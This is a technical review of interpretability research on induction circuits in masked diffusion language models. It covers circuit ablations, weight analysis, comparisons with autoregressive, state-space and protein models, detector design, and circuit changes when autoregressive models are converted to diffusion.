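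The need for visible neighbours could matter during generation. LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a run of masks, so only the first mask has a real token beside it. If LLaDA had this circuit, it could copy a passage from the prompt one token at a time, starting at the first mask and using each copied token to find the next. In the middle of a long run of masks, the circuit would have nothing to match, so it would give little help to a sampler that fills many positions at once, even if the prompt contained the exact passage. This is only a prediction, because none of the experiments on the small models tested generation.

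### Reading the circuit from the weights

The ablations show which heads matter. To see how those heads work together, Catruna and Radoi read the weights directly. They first had to remove LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream at each position before a layer reads it. The amount of rescaling depends on the whole stream, so with LayerNorm in place a score doesn't split neatly into contributions from separate heads.

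They took the finished models and replaced the scale LayerNorm computes at each position with a constant estimated from training data. This made LayerNorm a fixed linear operation that they could merge into the neighbouring weights. Brief further training restored the models' performance, and the two-layer models ended with a perplexity of 117.2, compared with 117.5 originally. The forward induction score changed more, falling from 4.13 to 3.67 nats with two layers and rising from 4.47 to 4.64 with three. The six models in the ablation table are these modified versions.

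Without LayerNorm, the residual stream that layer 1 reads is a plain sum of the token embedding, the positional embedding and the outputs of the 16 layer-0 heads. The attention score from the mask at position $i$ to the source at position $j$ therefore splits into one term for each pair of components:

$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_a\sum_b\big(W_Q\,a_i\big)\cdot\big(W_K\,b_j\big)$$

Here $a_i$ runs over the components at the mask, $b_j$ runs over the components at the source, and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn them into queries and keys. With 18 components on each side, each induction head has up to 324 terms.

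If the proposed circuit is right, the largest term should be the one where the same neighbour head supplies both the query and the key. It was in every induction head that Catruna and Radoi selected, across all six models. This term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 logits, and every other term stayed below 2.4. Some induction heads relied on the previous-token head and others on the next-token head, and the researchers used this difference to assign each one to a pathway.

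This result is also evidence that the head does not rely mainly on a fixed distance to find the source. Such a rule could work in this test without comparing any words, because the two copies always lie 256 positions apart. But the terms that involve positional embeddings are too small for it to be the main mechanism, and a model trained on ordinary web text would have little use for it. The drop to 0.03 nats without matching neighbours is further evidence against it.

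A large term doesn't necessarily produce much attention, however. The softmax depends only on differences between positions, so a contribution that every position shares has no effect. At the low end of the range, even a full 2.7-logit lead would give the source only about 3% of the attention. A head with such a small main term also needs smaller terms, possibly including those from the heads that attend two places away.

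The remaining step is copying. If an induction head attends to token $t$, its direct effect on the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary is

$$W_U\,W_O\,W_V\,e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of $t$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into token scores. For a perfect copying head, the largest entry would always be the one for $t$ itself. Catruna and Radoi calculated this for one representative head. On a random sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise the score of that same token. Over the full vocabulary, the copied token came out on top about one time in five.

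A rate of one in five is far above chance (about one in 50,000) but modest for a copying mechanism. It is consistent with the probabilities implied by the induction score, which are also well below 1. However, the calculation covers only one head, and each model has four or five induction heads whose outputs add up, so a token that ranks second or third for one head could still rank first overall.

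The weight analysis and ablations apply only to the modified models. Catruna and Radoi acknowledge that the original models, which have LayerNorm, might work differently. The originals probably don't use a very different mechanism, because they already performed induction well and needed only brief further training after the change. Repeating the ablations on the originals would be a simple check, since ablation doesn't require the residual stream to split into linear parts.

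### Evidence from larger models

The lack of MLPs is a more serious limitation, because all diffusion language models in practical use have them. In autoregressive models, the induction mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers and MLPs, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The same could well be true of diffusion models.

The closest larger test comes from biology. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied ESM-3 (1.4 billion parameters) and ESM-C (600 million), ordinary transformers with MLPs that learned to fill in hidden amino acids. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written with one letter for each of the 20 standard types, and many proteins contain repeated segments. The models aren't diffusion language models, but they also read in both directions and predict a masked token.

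Both models were tested on recovering an amino acid hidden in one copy of a repeated segment. They succeeded at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when the copies differed in up to half of their amino acids. In the second case, the hidden amino acid was always next to one that differed between the copies, so a circuit that needed exact matches on both sides would have failed.

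To find the components responsible, Pomerants and colleagues estimated how much each attention head and MLP in ESM-3 affected the prediction. They compared each protein with an altered version in which similar amino acids replaced those in the intact copy. They then replaced the values of all but the most important components with those from the altered version. Keeping about 17% of the components was enough to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance on inexact repeats.

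Of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads, 149 consistently belonged to this circuit. Ninety-nine attended to positions at a fixed distance to the left or right, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and the other seven were induction heads. The induction heads attended from the gap to the corresponding place in the other copy and were the first heads to promote the right answer. So, as in the small diffusion models, heads that gather nearby context come first and induction heads come after them.

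ESM-3 probably needs so many fixed-distance heads because its alphabet is small. With 20 letters, there are only 400 combinations of left and right neighbours, so a random sequence of 200 letters will contain another position with the same two neighbours about 40% of the time. With two neighbours on each side, there are 160,000 combinations, so accidental matches are rare. In random text with 50,000 possible tokens, a single neighbour usually identifies the source. The five-token window may therefore depend on the vocabulary and the test as well as the number of heads.

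Much of the fixed-distance heads' influence on the induction heads passed through MLPs. The researchers estimated that the fixed-distance heads affected the MLPs about 2.7 times as strongly as they affected the induction heads directly. Some MLP neurons responded to groups of similar amino acids, which would help the model recognise repeated segments that are no longer identical. An attention-only model can't develop this part of the mechanism. If large diffusion language models have something similar, their induction heads might match words with related meanings as well as identical words.

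Natural text also differs from the test in that it contains many near-matches. Dozens of positions in an English document may follow "the", and several of those may also come before "of". If two sources each lead the other positions by 7 logits, each gets about 0.41 of the attention, instead of the 0.68 a single source would get. When both contain the same word, that word gets 0.81 in total, so the evidence for it is stronger. When they contain different words, the words compete, and grammar or meaning may determine which one the model predicts. Catruna and Radoi designed their test to exclude such cases, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the circuit supports in-context learning in natural language.

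Work on large diffusion language models has so far tested related behaviour without isolating the induction circuit. *BYOD* (2026) describes a way to convert autoregressive models to diffusion and tests whether the converted models can fill a gap by copying a word that appears later. Success would show that information can flow from right to left, but it would not identify the heads that carry it. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) ranks attention heads by their average attention distance. Removing the quarter with the longest distances harms accuracy much more than removing the quarter with the shortest, especially when the evidence is far from the gap. Heads that retrieve a distant answer would produce this result whether they found it by matching neighbouring words or in some other way. Researchers would have to change the words next to the evidence and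 test whether the same heads still found it to distinguish these two possibilities.

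## What carries over from induction heads, and what does not?

Most of the induction-head account carries over to masked diffusion models. They need two layers for induction, learn it abruptly, and find the token to copy by its neighbours. The search starts differently because a masked position contains no token to search with, and the token to copy can be on either side of it.

The best evidence comes from Catruna and Radoi, who trained an autoregressive model to match each of their small diffusion models in depth, width, number of heads, training text and training steps. Only the training objective and the attention mask differ. The autoregressive models have no mask token, so they read the repeated random text intact and predict each scored token from the text to its left. Their scores are comparable with the diffusion models' forward scores, but the reverse test has no autoregressive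 counterpart.

### The two circuits part by part

| Part | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers needed | Two | Two | Yes |
| Emergence in training | Abrupt | Abrupt, and earlier | Yes |
| What marks the source | The token before it | The tokens before and after it | Yes, with next-token heads added |
| What the query is made from | The visible current token | The gap's neighbours, which earlier heads copy into the gap | No |
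| Composition | Mainly K-composition | Q-composition and K-composition | Partly |
| Copying | The value path raises the attended token's probability | The same | Yes |
| Where the source can be | Earlier text | Earlier or later text (4.13 and 4.07 nats) | Only the earlier half |

The evidence is stronger for some of these rows than for others. Catruna and Radoi tested whether induction needs two layers and measured when it emerges in both families. They traced the circuit only in the diffusion models, and compared it with the one Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues described in other autoregressive models. The autoregressive twins probably use that circuit, but a variant, such as the pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, would produce the same scores.

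Both families need two layers, but for slightly different reasons. A one-layer autoregressive model lacks only a usable key, while a one-layer masked model also lacks a usable query. An experiment with "smeared" keys, which mix in the previous position's key, could test this difference. Smeared keys were enough for the one-layer autoregressive models of Olsson and colleagues, but they shouldn't be enough for a one-layer masked model, because its query would still come from the mask token alone. Smearing the queries as well should be enough. These two predictions are inferred from the circuit and are not experimental results.

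The diffusion models made the jump to induction earlier than their autoregressive twins. All the jumps came between about 8,000 and 24,000 steps, or roughly 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens at 65,536 tokens per step. Olsson and colleagues saw the jump after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, though with different models and text. The diffusion models' earlier jump is surprising because their training scores only the tokens it hides, a little over a third on average, while autoregressive training scores nearly every token, about 2.7 times as many per step.

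Catruna and Radoi don't explain the head start, but two explanations seem plausible. One is that a bidirectional model has more chances to copy. If a name occurs three times, an autoregressive model can copy it at the second and third occurrences, while a masked model can also copy it at the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that in contexts of about 4,000 tokens, about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the web pages both families trained on, have already appeared earlier in the context. The share would be lower for the 512-token sequences used here.

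The other explanation is that the match itself may be easier to learn in the diffusion model. An autoregressive induction head compares the embedding of "raised" at the current position with what the previous-token head wrote about "raised" at the source. These are two different encodings of one word, so the head's query and key matrices have to learn to translate between them. In the diffusion model, the same neighbour head writes both vectors, so they are already similar. Nobody has tested whether this speeds up training.

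Copying has changed least, differing only in where the head writes the result. An autoregressive head writes it at "raised", where the model predicts the next word, while a diffusion head writes it in the gap.

### Where the diffusion model's advantage comes from

In the forward test, the two-layer diffusion models score higher than their twins. The diffusion models might be better at induction, or they might benefit from seeing the text to the right of the gap. To separate these possibilities, Catruna and Radoi controlled which of the four tokens on each side of the gap were visible. They left the rest of the source passage intact and added masks far from the gap to keep the total number of masks the same in every condition. The table gives the averages for the two-layer models.

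| Model | Visible next to the gap | Induction score (nats) | Increase in the right token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Left side | 3.46 | About 32 times |
| Diffusion | Left side only | 2.23 | About 9 times |
| Diffusion | Both sides | 4.39 | About 81 times |

The diffusion model does clearly worse than its twin when both have the same local information. It does better only when it can use context on both sides, and the three-layer models show the same pattern. Its advantage therefore comes from the extra context, not from a stronger version of one-sided induction.

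The score with both sides visible is close to the sum of the two one-sided scores. Because the scores are logarithms, adding them corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Each side alone multiplies the right token's probability by about 9, and both together multiply it by about 9 × 9. Independent clues combine this way, so the result supports the idea of two separate pathways. It is also consistent with the ablations, since hiding the right-hand neighbours lowers the score by 2.16 nats and removing the next-token head from a two-layer model lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. The ablations used models without LayerNorm and this test used the original models, so the agreement is some evidence that the originals work the same way.

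It is less clear why the diffusion model is weaker with only the left side, possibly because it rarely trains on that case. When half of the tokens are masked, only one masked token in 16 has its two nearest left neighbours visible and its two nearest right neighbours hidden, and the share is smaller at any other noise level. An autoregressive model makes every prediction from the left side alone. The diffusion model also has to divide the same 16 heads per layer between both sides. More training alone probably wouldn't close the gap, because induction peaked at about 150,000 of the 250,000 steps.

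Another possible reason is that the models differ in general quality. The two-layer autoregressive models reach a validation perplexity of 64.5, compared with 117.5 for the diffusion models. That is a difference of 0.6 nats per token, but 117.5 is only an upper bound, so the true difference may be smaller. The two perplexities also measure different tasks, since the diffusion loss includes predictions made when most of the text is hidden. We therefore can't use them to correct the induction scores, but they do make it unlikely that the diffusion models score higher with both sides visible because they are better language models overall.

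The induction score also limits the comparison, because a model can score higher either by predicting repeated text well or by predicting the random control text badly. Autoregressive and diffusion models could differ in how badly they predict random text. Publishing the two log probabilities separately would show whether they do.

### Models that copy without attention

State-space models are a useful control for diffusion models, which keep attention but give up left-to-right prediction. State-space models read from left to right but compress the text so far into a fixed-size state instead of attending to earlier positions. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models to look up pairs, so that after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" the answer is "3". They corrupted the key "C" and then restored the original internal vector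 at one position, just before the second layer. In the largest attention model, restoring the vector at "3" raised the right answer's probability from about 5% to 100%, so the model had stored the key alongside its value, as induction requires. In the largest model of the state-space design Mamba, restoring that vector had almost no effect, while restoring the one at the final position returned the probability to its original 90%. Mamba had already found the answer in its first layer. It relied on a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it, much as a previous-token head does. Without the convolution, Mamba failed the task. On a second task, where a key and its value could be several tokens apart, Mamba without the convolution learned two-layer induction instead.

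Larger state-space models copy too. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated a random token several times, each time with different random tokens after it, and ended the prompt on the same token. The models favoured the tokens that had followed it before. The researchers then removed the channels (single dimensions of the state-space layer's output) that seemed most important for this. Removing 5% of channels this way cut the effect by 98% in Mamba and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, while removing random channels cut it by 6% and 11%. At 1% the results were mixed, and in Falcon-Mamba removing random channels had the larger effect. The researchers don't treat the channels as equivalent to induction heads. They also chose the channels by their influence on the same prediction they later measured, so the test shows that copying depends on a small part of the layer, but not how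 the layer matches the repeated token. The two studies suggest that linking a token to its neighbour and retrieving it later is a common solution wherever repetition helps prediction, although using attention heads for both steps is specific to transformers.

### What uniform noise should change

Catruna and Radoi studied only models trained with masking, and they warn that models trained with uniform noise may not learn the same circuit. No experiment has settled whether they do, so what follows is inference from the circuit and the noise process.

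In the passage "The bank raised seven on Monday", noise has replaced "rates" with "seven". The model should still need neighbour heads and Q-composition to repair it. Although it can form a query from "seven" before any neighbour head has acted, that query would match other occurrences of "seven" rather than a

place between "raised" and "on". The visible word can serve as a third clue. If it is the original, the source contains the same word and the match becomes sharper, while a random word will seldom cause a false match, because a word drawn uniformly from 50,000 has at most about a 1% chance of occurring anywhere in a text of 512 tokens. For the same reason, a corrupted neighbour rarely causes a false match, though it removes a clue much as a mask would.

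The model has a further decision to make, which is whether to trust the visible word at all. In a common version of uniform noise, used by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unifusion*, a token survives with probability $1-t$ and is otherwise replaced by a random draw from all $S$ tokens in the vocabulary. Let $p$ be the probability that the surrounding text gives to the visible word. If $p$ is small, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the word is the original as

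$$\frac{P(\text{original})}{P(\text{replaced})}\approx\frac{S\,p\,(1-t)}{t}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $t=0.5$, the odds are 5 to 1 that a word with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 given its context is the original rather than a random replacement. The odds favor the original because a random draw would produce that particular word only 1 time in 50,000. At $t=0.9$ the odds fall to about 0.56 to 1, so the model should lean towards replacing the word.

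So an induction circuit in a uniform-noise model should find what belongs in the position and make the visible word less credible when it conflicts with the source. How strong the conflict must be depends on $t$. An estimate of the noise level is therefore more useful to a uniform-noise model than to a masked model, but the uniform-noise model can't get one by counting masks.

Attention from a position to itself should also become useful, since it retrieves a visible word that is often right instead of a mask token. We should expect induction even at positions that hold the correct word, because the model has to confirm those words as well as replace the wrong ones.

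### When the prediction is read one position earlier

Some models converted from autoregressive ones still predict each token from the position before it, as the original models did and as the hybrid models of Charpentier and Samuel do. In Dream, for example, the vector at position $i$ predicts the token at position $i+1$ (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *Dream 7B*). Ye, Xie and colleagues took this method from DiffuLLaMA, an earlier conversion of Llama that *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) credits with introducing it. LLaDA, which was not converted from an autoregressive model, predicts each token at its own masked position.

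This shift could keep the old induction circuit usable. Consider a model like Dream with this text:

The bank raised rates on Monday. The bank raised [MASK] on Monday.

The model predicts the missing word at the position of the second "raised", which is visible. An inherited induction head can therefore form its query from that word and copy "rates" as it did in the parent, without Q-composition. Removing the causal attention mask also lets the same query match a source later in the text, although the parent was never trained with keys to the right of the query.

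The inherited circuit should still run into three problems, all of which are predictions and not measurements:

- It fails if the token before the gap is also masked. At a noise level of 0.5, this is true of half the gaps.
- The gap itself becomes a false match. Its own previous token is "raised", so the inherited previous-token head gives it the same kind of key as the source. The parent's causal mask hid this position from "raised", but the converted model has to learn to ignore it. Otherwise the gap could take half the attention and return only a mask token.
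- The right-hand clue no longer lines up. From the second "raised", where the query forms, "on" is two places to the right. From the source, "rates", it is one place to the right. One next-token head can't serve both sides of the comparison, as it does in the models of Catruna and Radoi, so the model would need two heads with different offsets.

The third problem offers a clear test. In an unshifted model, the largest part of an induction head's attention score comes from matching one neighbour head with itself, but in a shifted model the right-hand pathway should pair two different heads.

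*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) proves that a transformer loses no expressive power when it predicts each masked token from the position before it. A shifted model can therefore represent the same predictions, but training could still lead to a different circuit. Measurements in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) suggest that converted models keep much of their inherited circuitry on tasks that depend mainly on the preceding text.

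Not every conversion uses the shift. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) calls it standard, and *TESS 2* (2025) found that it made training converge faster. But *BlockVLA* (2026), on robot control, reports better results without it. After 5,000 training steps, the unshifted model succeeded on 59.6% of tasks and the shifted one on 51.2%. By 40,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 1.6 percentage points (95.8% against 94.2%). This is weak evidence about language models because robot actions aren't text, but it means we have to check each converted model separately.

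Jiang and colleagues combined the shift with uniform noise. They converted GPT-2 directly, gradually opening its causal attention to both directions, and got about the same text quality as when they trained it on masks first. In such a model, the word to be kept or replaced is one place to the right of the position where the model predicts it. To use that word, the model needs a head that attends one place to the right, which GPT-2 can't have had under its causal mask. If this reasoning is correct, such a next-token head should be among the first new parts to form during conversion, before any change to the induction heads.

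### Why a standard detector could miss these heads

The prefix-matching test is still a common way to find induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the test's score as a behavioural proxy for the full mechanism. *FlexModel* (2023) repeats a 50-token passage, so it scores each head by its average attention to the position 49 places back, just after the earlier copy of the current token.

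In an unshifted diffusion model, the head sits in the gap and looks for the token at the same place in the other copy. With a passage of 50 tokens, the distances are:

| Model | Where the head forms its query | Source in the earlier copy | Source in the later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Token before the predicted one | 49 back | Out of reach |
| Masked diffusion, unshifted | The gap itself | 50 back | 50 forward |
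| Masked diffusion, shifted | Token before the gap | 49 back | 51 forward |

A diffusion head that put all its attention on the right source would therefore score zero on the standard test. The usual test text also contains no masks, but the loss in masked diffusion counts only hidden tokens, so training doesn't directly reward a head for finding a copy of a word that is already visible. A test that only hides tokens or only corrects the distance could still miss the head.

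A better score uses only hidden positions and looks for the matching position in the other copy, whichever side it is on:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}A_{i,\,c(i)}$$

Here $H$ is the set of hidden positions, $|H|$ is their number, and $c(i)$ is the position in the intact copy that corresponds to $i$. For a shifted model, $A_{i-1,\,c(i)}$ replaces $A_{i,\,c(i)}$. Catruna and Radoi measured attention from the mask to the source in this way, and Pomerants and colleagues scored their protein models on attention between aligned positions. The distance between the copies should vary from text to text, so that a head that always attends 50 positions back isn't mistaken for one that compares words.

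The choice of detector could easily distort a comparison between models. The standard test might find induction heads in Dream, where the old distance still applies to earlier sources, and none in LLaDA, even if the two models differ only in the position where their predictions are read. Readers could then wrongly conclude that Dream inherited its ability to copy and that LLaDA never learned to.

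## What happens to circuits when an autoregressive model is converted to diffusion?

Conversion to diffusion replaces most of a model's strongest internal connections, at least on the few tasks researchers have examined, although more survive than chance would predict. Kong and colleagues found this by comparing two converted models with their autoregressive originals. They conclude that conversion largely preserves the old pathways on tasks that need only the preceding text, and reorganises them on tasks that depend on the whole text. Their numbers only partly support this conclusion, and the study doesn't establish whether induction heads survive.

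### Two pairs of models and four tasks

The converted models are Dream, made from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA, made from LLaMA-2-7B. Each keeps its parent's architecture and starts from its parent's weights, so every attention head has a direct counterpart in the parent. But conversion changes the objective, the training data and the way the model generates text all at once, so Kong and colleagues attribute the differences they find to conversion as a whole rather than to any one of these changes.

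They chose four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-Than:** complete "The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year" with a later year.
- **Countdown:** combine given numbers to reach a target. For 4, 6 and 8 with a target of 24, one answer is 6 × (8 − 4).
- **Semantic infilling:** restore a missing phrase, such as "fresh vegetables" in "The chef chopped the … and added them to the boiling soup".

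They class the first two tasks as "causal", meaning that the preceding text is enough, and the other two as "global". To make this less subjective, they measured how much a diffusion model's uncertainty about a token falls when it can see everything else and not only the text to the left:

$$\Delta H=H(x_t\mid x_{<t})-H(x_t\mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $x_{\setminus t}$ is the whole text with token $t$ masked. A positive value makes a task global. Dream and LLaDA gave the same grouping. However, even a slight benefit from later text is enough to make a task global, and extra context can't make an ideal predictor less certain on average.

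Converting the models to diffusion made both worse at the causal tasks and better at the global ones. On indirect object identification, a causal task, accuracy fell from 97.2% in LLaMA-2 to 87.6% in DiffuLLaMA. On Countdown, a global task, it rose from 23.6% in Qwen to 47.7% in Dream.

For the circuit analysis, Kong and colleagues used 500 examples per task that both models in a pair had solved. This avoids comparing one model's success with the other's failure. However, Dream solved about 1,190 of the 2,500 Countdown puzzles, and Qwen solved only 507 of those. The analysis therefore excludes the roughly 685 puzzles that Dream solved and Qwen didn't, where we would most expect to find a new mechanism.

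### From a million connections to a thousand

In this kind of analysis, a circuit is a network of components (attention heads and MLPs) joined by edges. An edge from one component to another means the second reads the first's output from the residual stream. Each head has separate edges into its query, key and value. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives about 1.6 million possible edges.

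Activation patching could test each edge, but it would take a separate run for every one. Kong and colleagues instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates all the effects together. They ran each model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one with a different right answer. For Greater-Than, for example, they changed the year 1352 to 1301. For the diffusion models, the masks stayed the same in both prompts, and only the visible text changed. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is approximately

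$$a_{u\to v}\approx\big(z_u^{\text{corrupted}}-z_u^{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\bar g_v$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$, and $\bar g_v$ is the gradient, which measures how strongly the final prediction responds to small changes in what $v$ reads. If the output of $u$ changes by 2 units and the gradient is 0.3 per unit (invented figures), the edge scores 0.6. The gradient is an average over several points between the two prompts, because a single point can mislead. A head that already puts 98% of its attention on one token hardly responds to a small change, even if a larger one would redirect it completely.

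For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 edges with the largest scores, positive or negative. They describe these edges as a sparse summary, not the complete circuit.

To compare two sets of edges, they used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 1,000 share $s$ edges, the overlap is

$$J=\frac{s}{2000-s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{2000J}{1+J}$$

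An overlap of 0.193 therefore means the two sets share about 324 edges, not 193. Two random sets of 1,000 edges drawn from 1.6 million would share fewer than one on average.

The other main measure is the depth centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by attribution:

$$\mathrm{CoG}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

Here $A_l$ is the total attribution of the components in layer $l$. If 60% of the attribution is in layer 2 and 40% in layer 20, the centre of gravity is 9.2, even though layer 9 has no attribution.

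### What changed

The table gives the results for both pairs, with the Jaccard overlaps converted to numbers of shared edges and shared components. The components are the 100 with the highest total attribution in each model.

| Task | Pair | Jaccard overlap of edges | Shared edges of 1,000 | Shared components of 100 | Centre of gravity, parent to converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 19 | 17.5 to 20.4 |
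| Indirect object | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 22 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 68 | 18.7 to 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 21 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 17 | 16.5 to 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 15 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 60 | 13.7 to 3.8 |
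| Semantic infilling | LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 22 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

Countdown shows the largest change. In both pairs, the centre of gravity moves down by almost 12 layers, from more than halfway up the network to less than a fifth of the way up. (Qwen and Dream each have 28 layers, and LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA each have 32.) Resampling the prompts barely affects the shift, with 95% intervals of 11.1 to 12.2 layers for Qwen/Dream and 11.2 to 12.4 for LLaMA-2/DiffuLLaMA. The shift also persists when the analysis keeps anywhere from 50 to 1,000 edges.

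On indirect object identification, the circuit's centre of gravity moves to slightly later layers instead. These pathways are harder to call preserved, though, because about two-thirds of Qwen's strongest edges and five-sixths of LLaMA-2's are not among the strongest edges in the converted model.

### Does the type of task explain the pattern?

The overlaps in Qwen and Dream don't fit the idea that conversion preserves pathways on causal tasks and replaces them on global ones, which would give the two causal tasks the higher overlaps. Semantic infilling, a global task, has an overlap of 0.225, against 0.193 for indirect object identification, a causal one. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two may be about equal, but infilling is clearly no less preserved. In LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, the edge overlaps are in the expected order, but all of them are low. The shared components in that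 pair don't distinguish causal from global tasks, since indirect object identification and semantic infilling both share 22 of 100, where chance alone would give 9 or 10.

Depth fits the theory better, though Greater-Than fits less neatly. The preceding text is enough to solve this task, yet its circuit's centre of gravity moves 4.3 layers earlier in one model pair and 5.6 in the other. Kong and colleagues call this shift mild, and it is much smaller than the shift on Countdown, but it still suggests that tasks differ by degree rather than falling into two distinct kinds.

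The depth result for semantic infilling also depends more than it should on the number of denoising steps. The main analysis used three steps for Dream and found a centre of gravity of 3.8, while a separate check found 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. At two or four steps, the shift is only about 3 layers, less than on Greater-Than. It's hard to see why three steps would give such a different result from both two and four. One of the analyses may contain an error, and someone should rerun both before anyone relies on this result.

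The overlap also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. When Kong and colleagues corrupted the indirect-object prompts by swapping in the other name from the sentence, the overlap rose to 0.390, or about 561 shared edges, but the depth pattern stayed much the same. The study's claims about depth are therefore more robust than its claims about which particular edges survive.

The published lists of each model's top 30 edges cast further doubt on the main result. On indirect object identification, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA share 20 of the 30, while Qwen and Dream share only 3. On Countdown, the LLaMA-2 pair shares 3 and the Qwen pair shares 12. By these lists, Countdown seems better preserved than indirect object identification for Qwen and Dream, the opposite of the main result. The lists also conflict with the reported overlaps. If the LLaMA-2 pair shares 20 of its top 30 edges on indirect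 object identification, it must share at least 20 of its top 50, for an overlap of at least 0.25. But the highest overlap reported for that task, at any set size from 50 to 1,000, is 0.123. The lists may come from an earlier extraction or use a different ranking.

The comparison also lacks a control, which would be Qwen trained further on Dream's data with its original objective. That training would change some edges too, and we don't know how many, so we can't tell whether an overlap of 0.193 is low or high. The only related figure is for consecutive denoising steps within a converted model, which share more than 70% of their selected components.

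### Another explanation for the shift in depth

The difference in depth could come from the masks rather than the type of task. Dream and DiffuLLaMA predict each token from the position before it, so they predict a one-word answer at the end of a prompt from the last visible word, as their autoregressive parents do. In indirect object identification, for example, the model predicts "Mary" at the position of "to".

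If a longer answer is entirely masked at the start, the model predicts only its first token from the last word of the prompt. It has to predict every later token from a position that contains a mask, so early layers must first bring information to that position, as the neighbour heads do in the small diffusion models of Catruna and Radoi.

The size of the shift follows the share of answer tokens that the model must predict from a mask at the first step:

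| Task | Predicted from a mask, Dream | Predicted from a mask, DiffuLLaMA | Change in centre of gravity, Dream | Change in centre of gravity, DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Greater-Than | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −4.3 | −5.6 |
| Semantic infilling | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | −9.9 | −9.2 |
| Countdown | 11 of 12 | 12 of 13 | −11.7 | −11.8 |

This explanation also accounts for Greater-Than, unlike the division into causal and global tasks. But it is an inference from four tasks that differ in many other ways, and the result for one of them, infilling, is doubtful. Kong and colleagues tested the related idea that the number of denoising steps causes the shift, and found that raising the number from 2 to 8 on Greater-Than didn't increase the shift. Their test doesn't show whether this explanation is right, because the length of the masked answer stayed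 the same.

A better test would keep the task the same and change only the masks. In "John gave a toy to Mary", the experimenter could mask "to" as well as "Mary". The preceding text would still determine the name, so the circuit should stay where it is if its location depends on the type of task, but move earlier if it depends on the masks. For Countdown, the experimenter could reveal the whole expression except one number, leaving a visible token just before the gap. If masks cause the shift, it should shrink, even though the task would still depend on the whole expression.

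### Do the early layers matter?

Attribution only estimates importance, so Kong and colleagues also ran an ablation on Countdown. They zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked components in layers 2–8 of a diffusion model, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions or of components from later layers left accuracy at 89.4%.

Ablating these components does large damage, so the model needs them. But without a matching test on the parent model, this doesn't show that conversion made them important. Every later layer builds on the early ones, so the same ablation might harm Qwen or LLaMA-2 just as badly. Separate results for components chosen at random from layers 2–8 would also show whether the selected components matter more than their neighbours.

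The starting accuracy of 91.2% is also puzzling. Kong and colleagues don't say which model it belongs to, and it is far above what either model scored on the full set (47.7% for Dream and 32.2% for DiffuLLaMA). Yet it is below the 100% we would expect on puzzles selected because both models had solved them.

If the model was Dream, the ablation may have missed its strongest edges. Of the 30 top edges listed for Dream on Countdown, 14 lie within the first two layers, 16 lie in layer 21 or above, and none touches layers 2–8. The list may be unreliable, but it shows why a single average is a weak measure of depth. A circuit with a centre of gravity of 4.8 could work mainly in the earliest and latest layers.

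### Are the components less specialised?

Kong and colleagues also argue that conversion spreads work over more components, each with a less specific role. Their main tool is the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final output matrix to show which tokens it promotes. On indirect object identification, they measured how much more weight each component gave to names than to other words among its top tokens, expressed as a natural log ratio. The median was 0.90 for Qwen and 0.89 for LLaMA-2, the parent models, so names had about 2.5 times the weight of other words. In the converted models, it was 0.31 for Dream and 0.05 for DiffuLLaMA, or about 1.4 and 1.05 times the weight.

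Both families agree on that measure, but not on a simpler one, the gap between a component's highest and second-highest token scores.

| Task | Qwen | Dream | LLaMA-2 | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (median) | 2.12 | Not computed | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Greater-Than (mean) | 3.11 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Semantic infilling (mean) | 3.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

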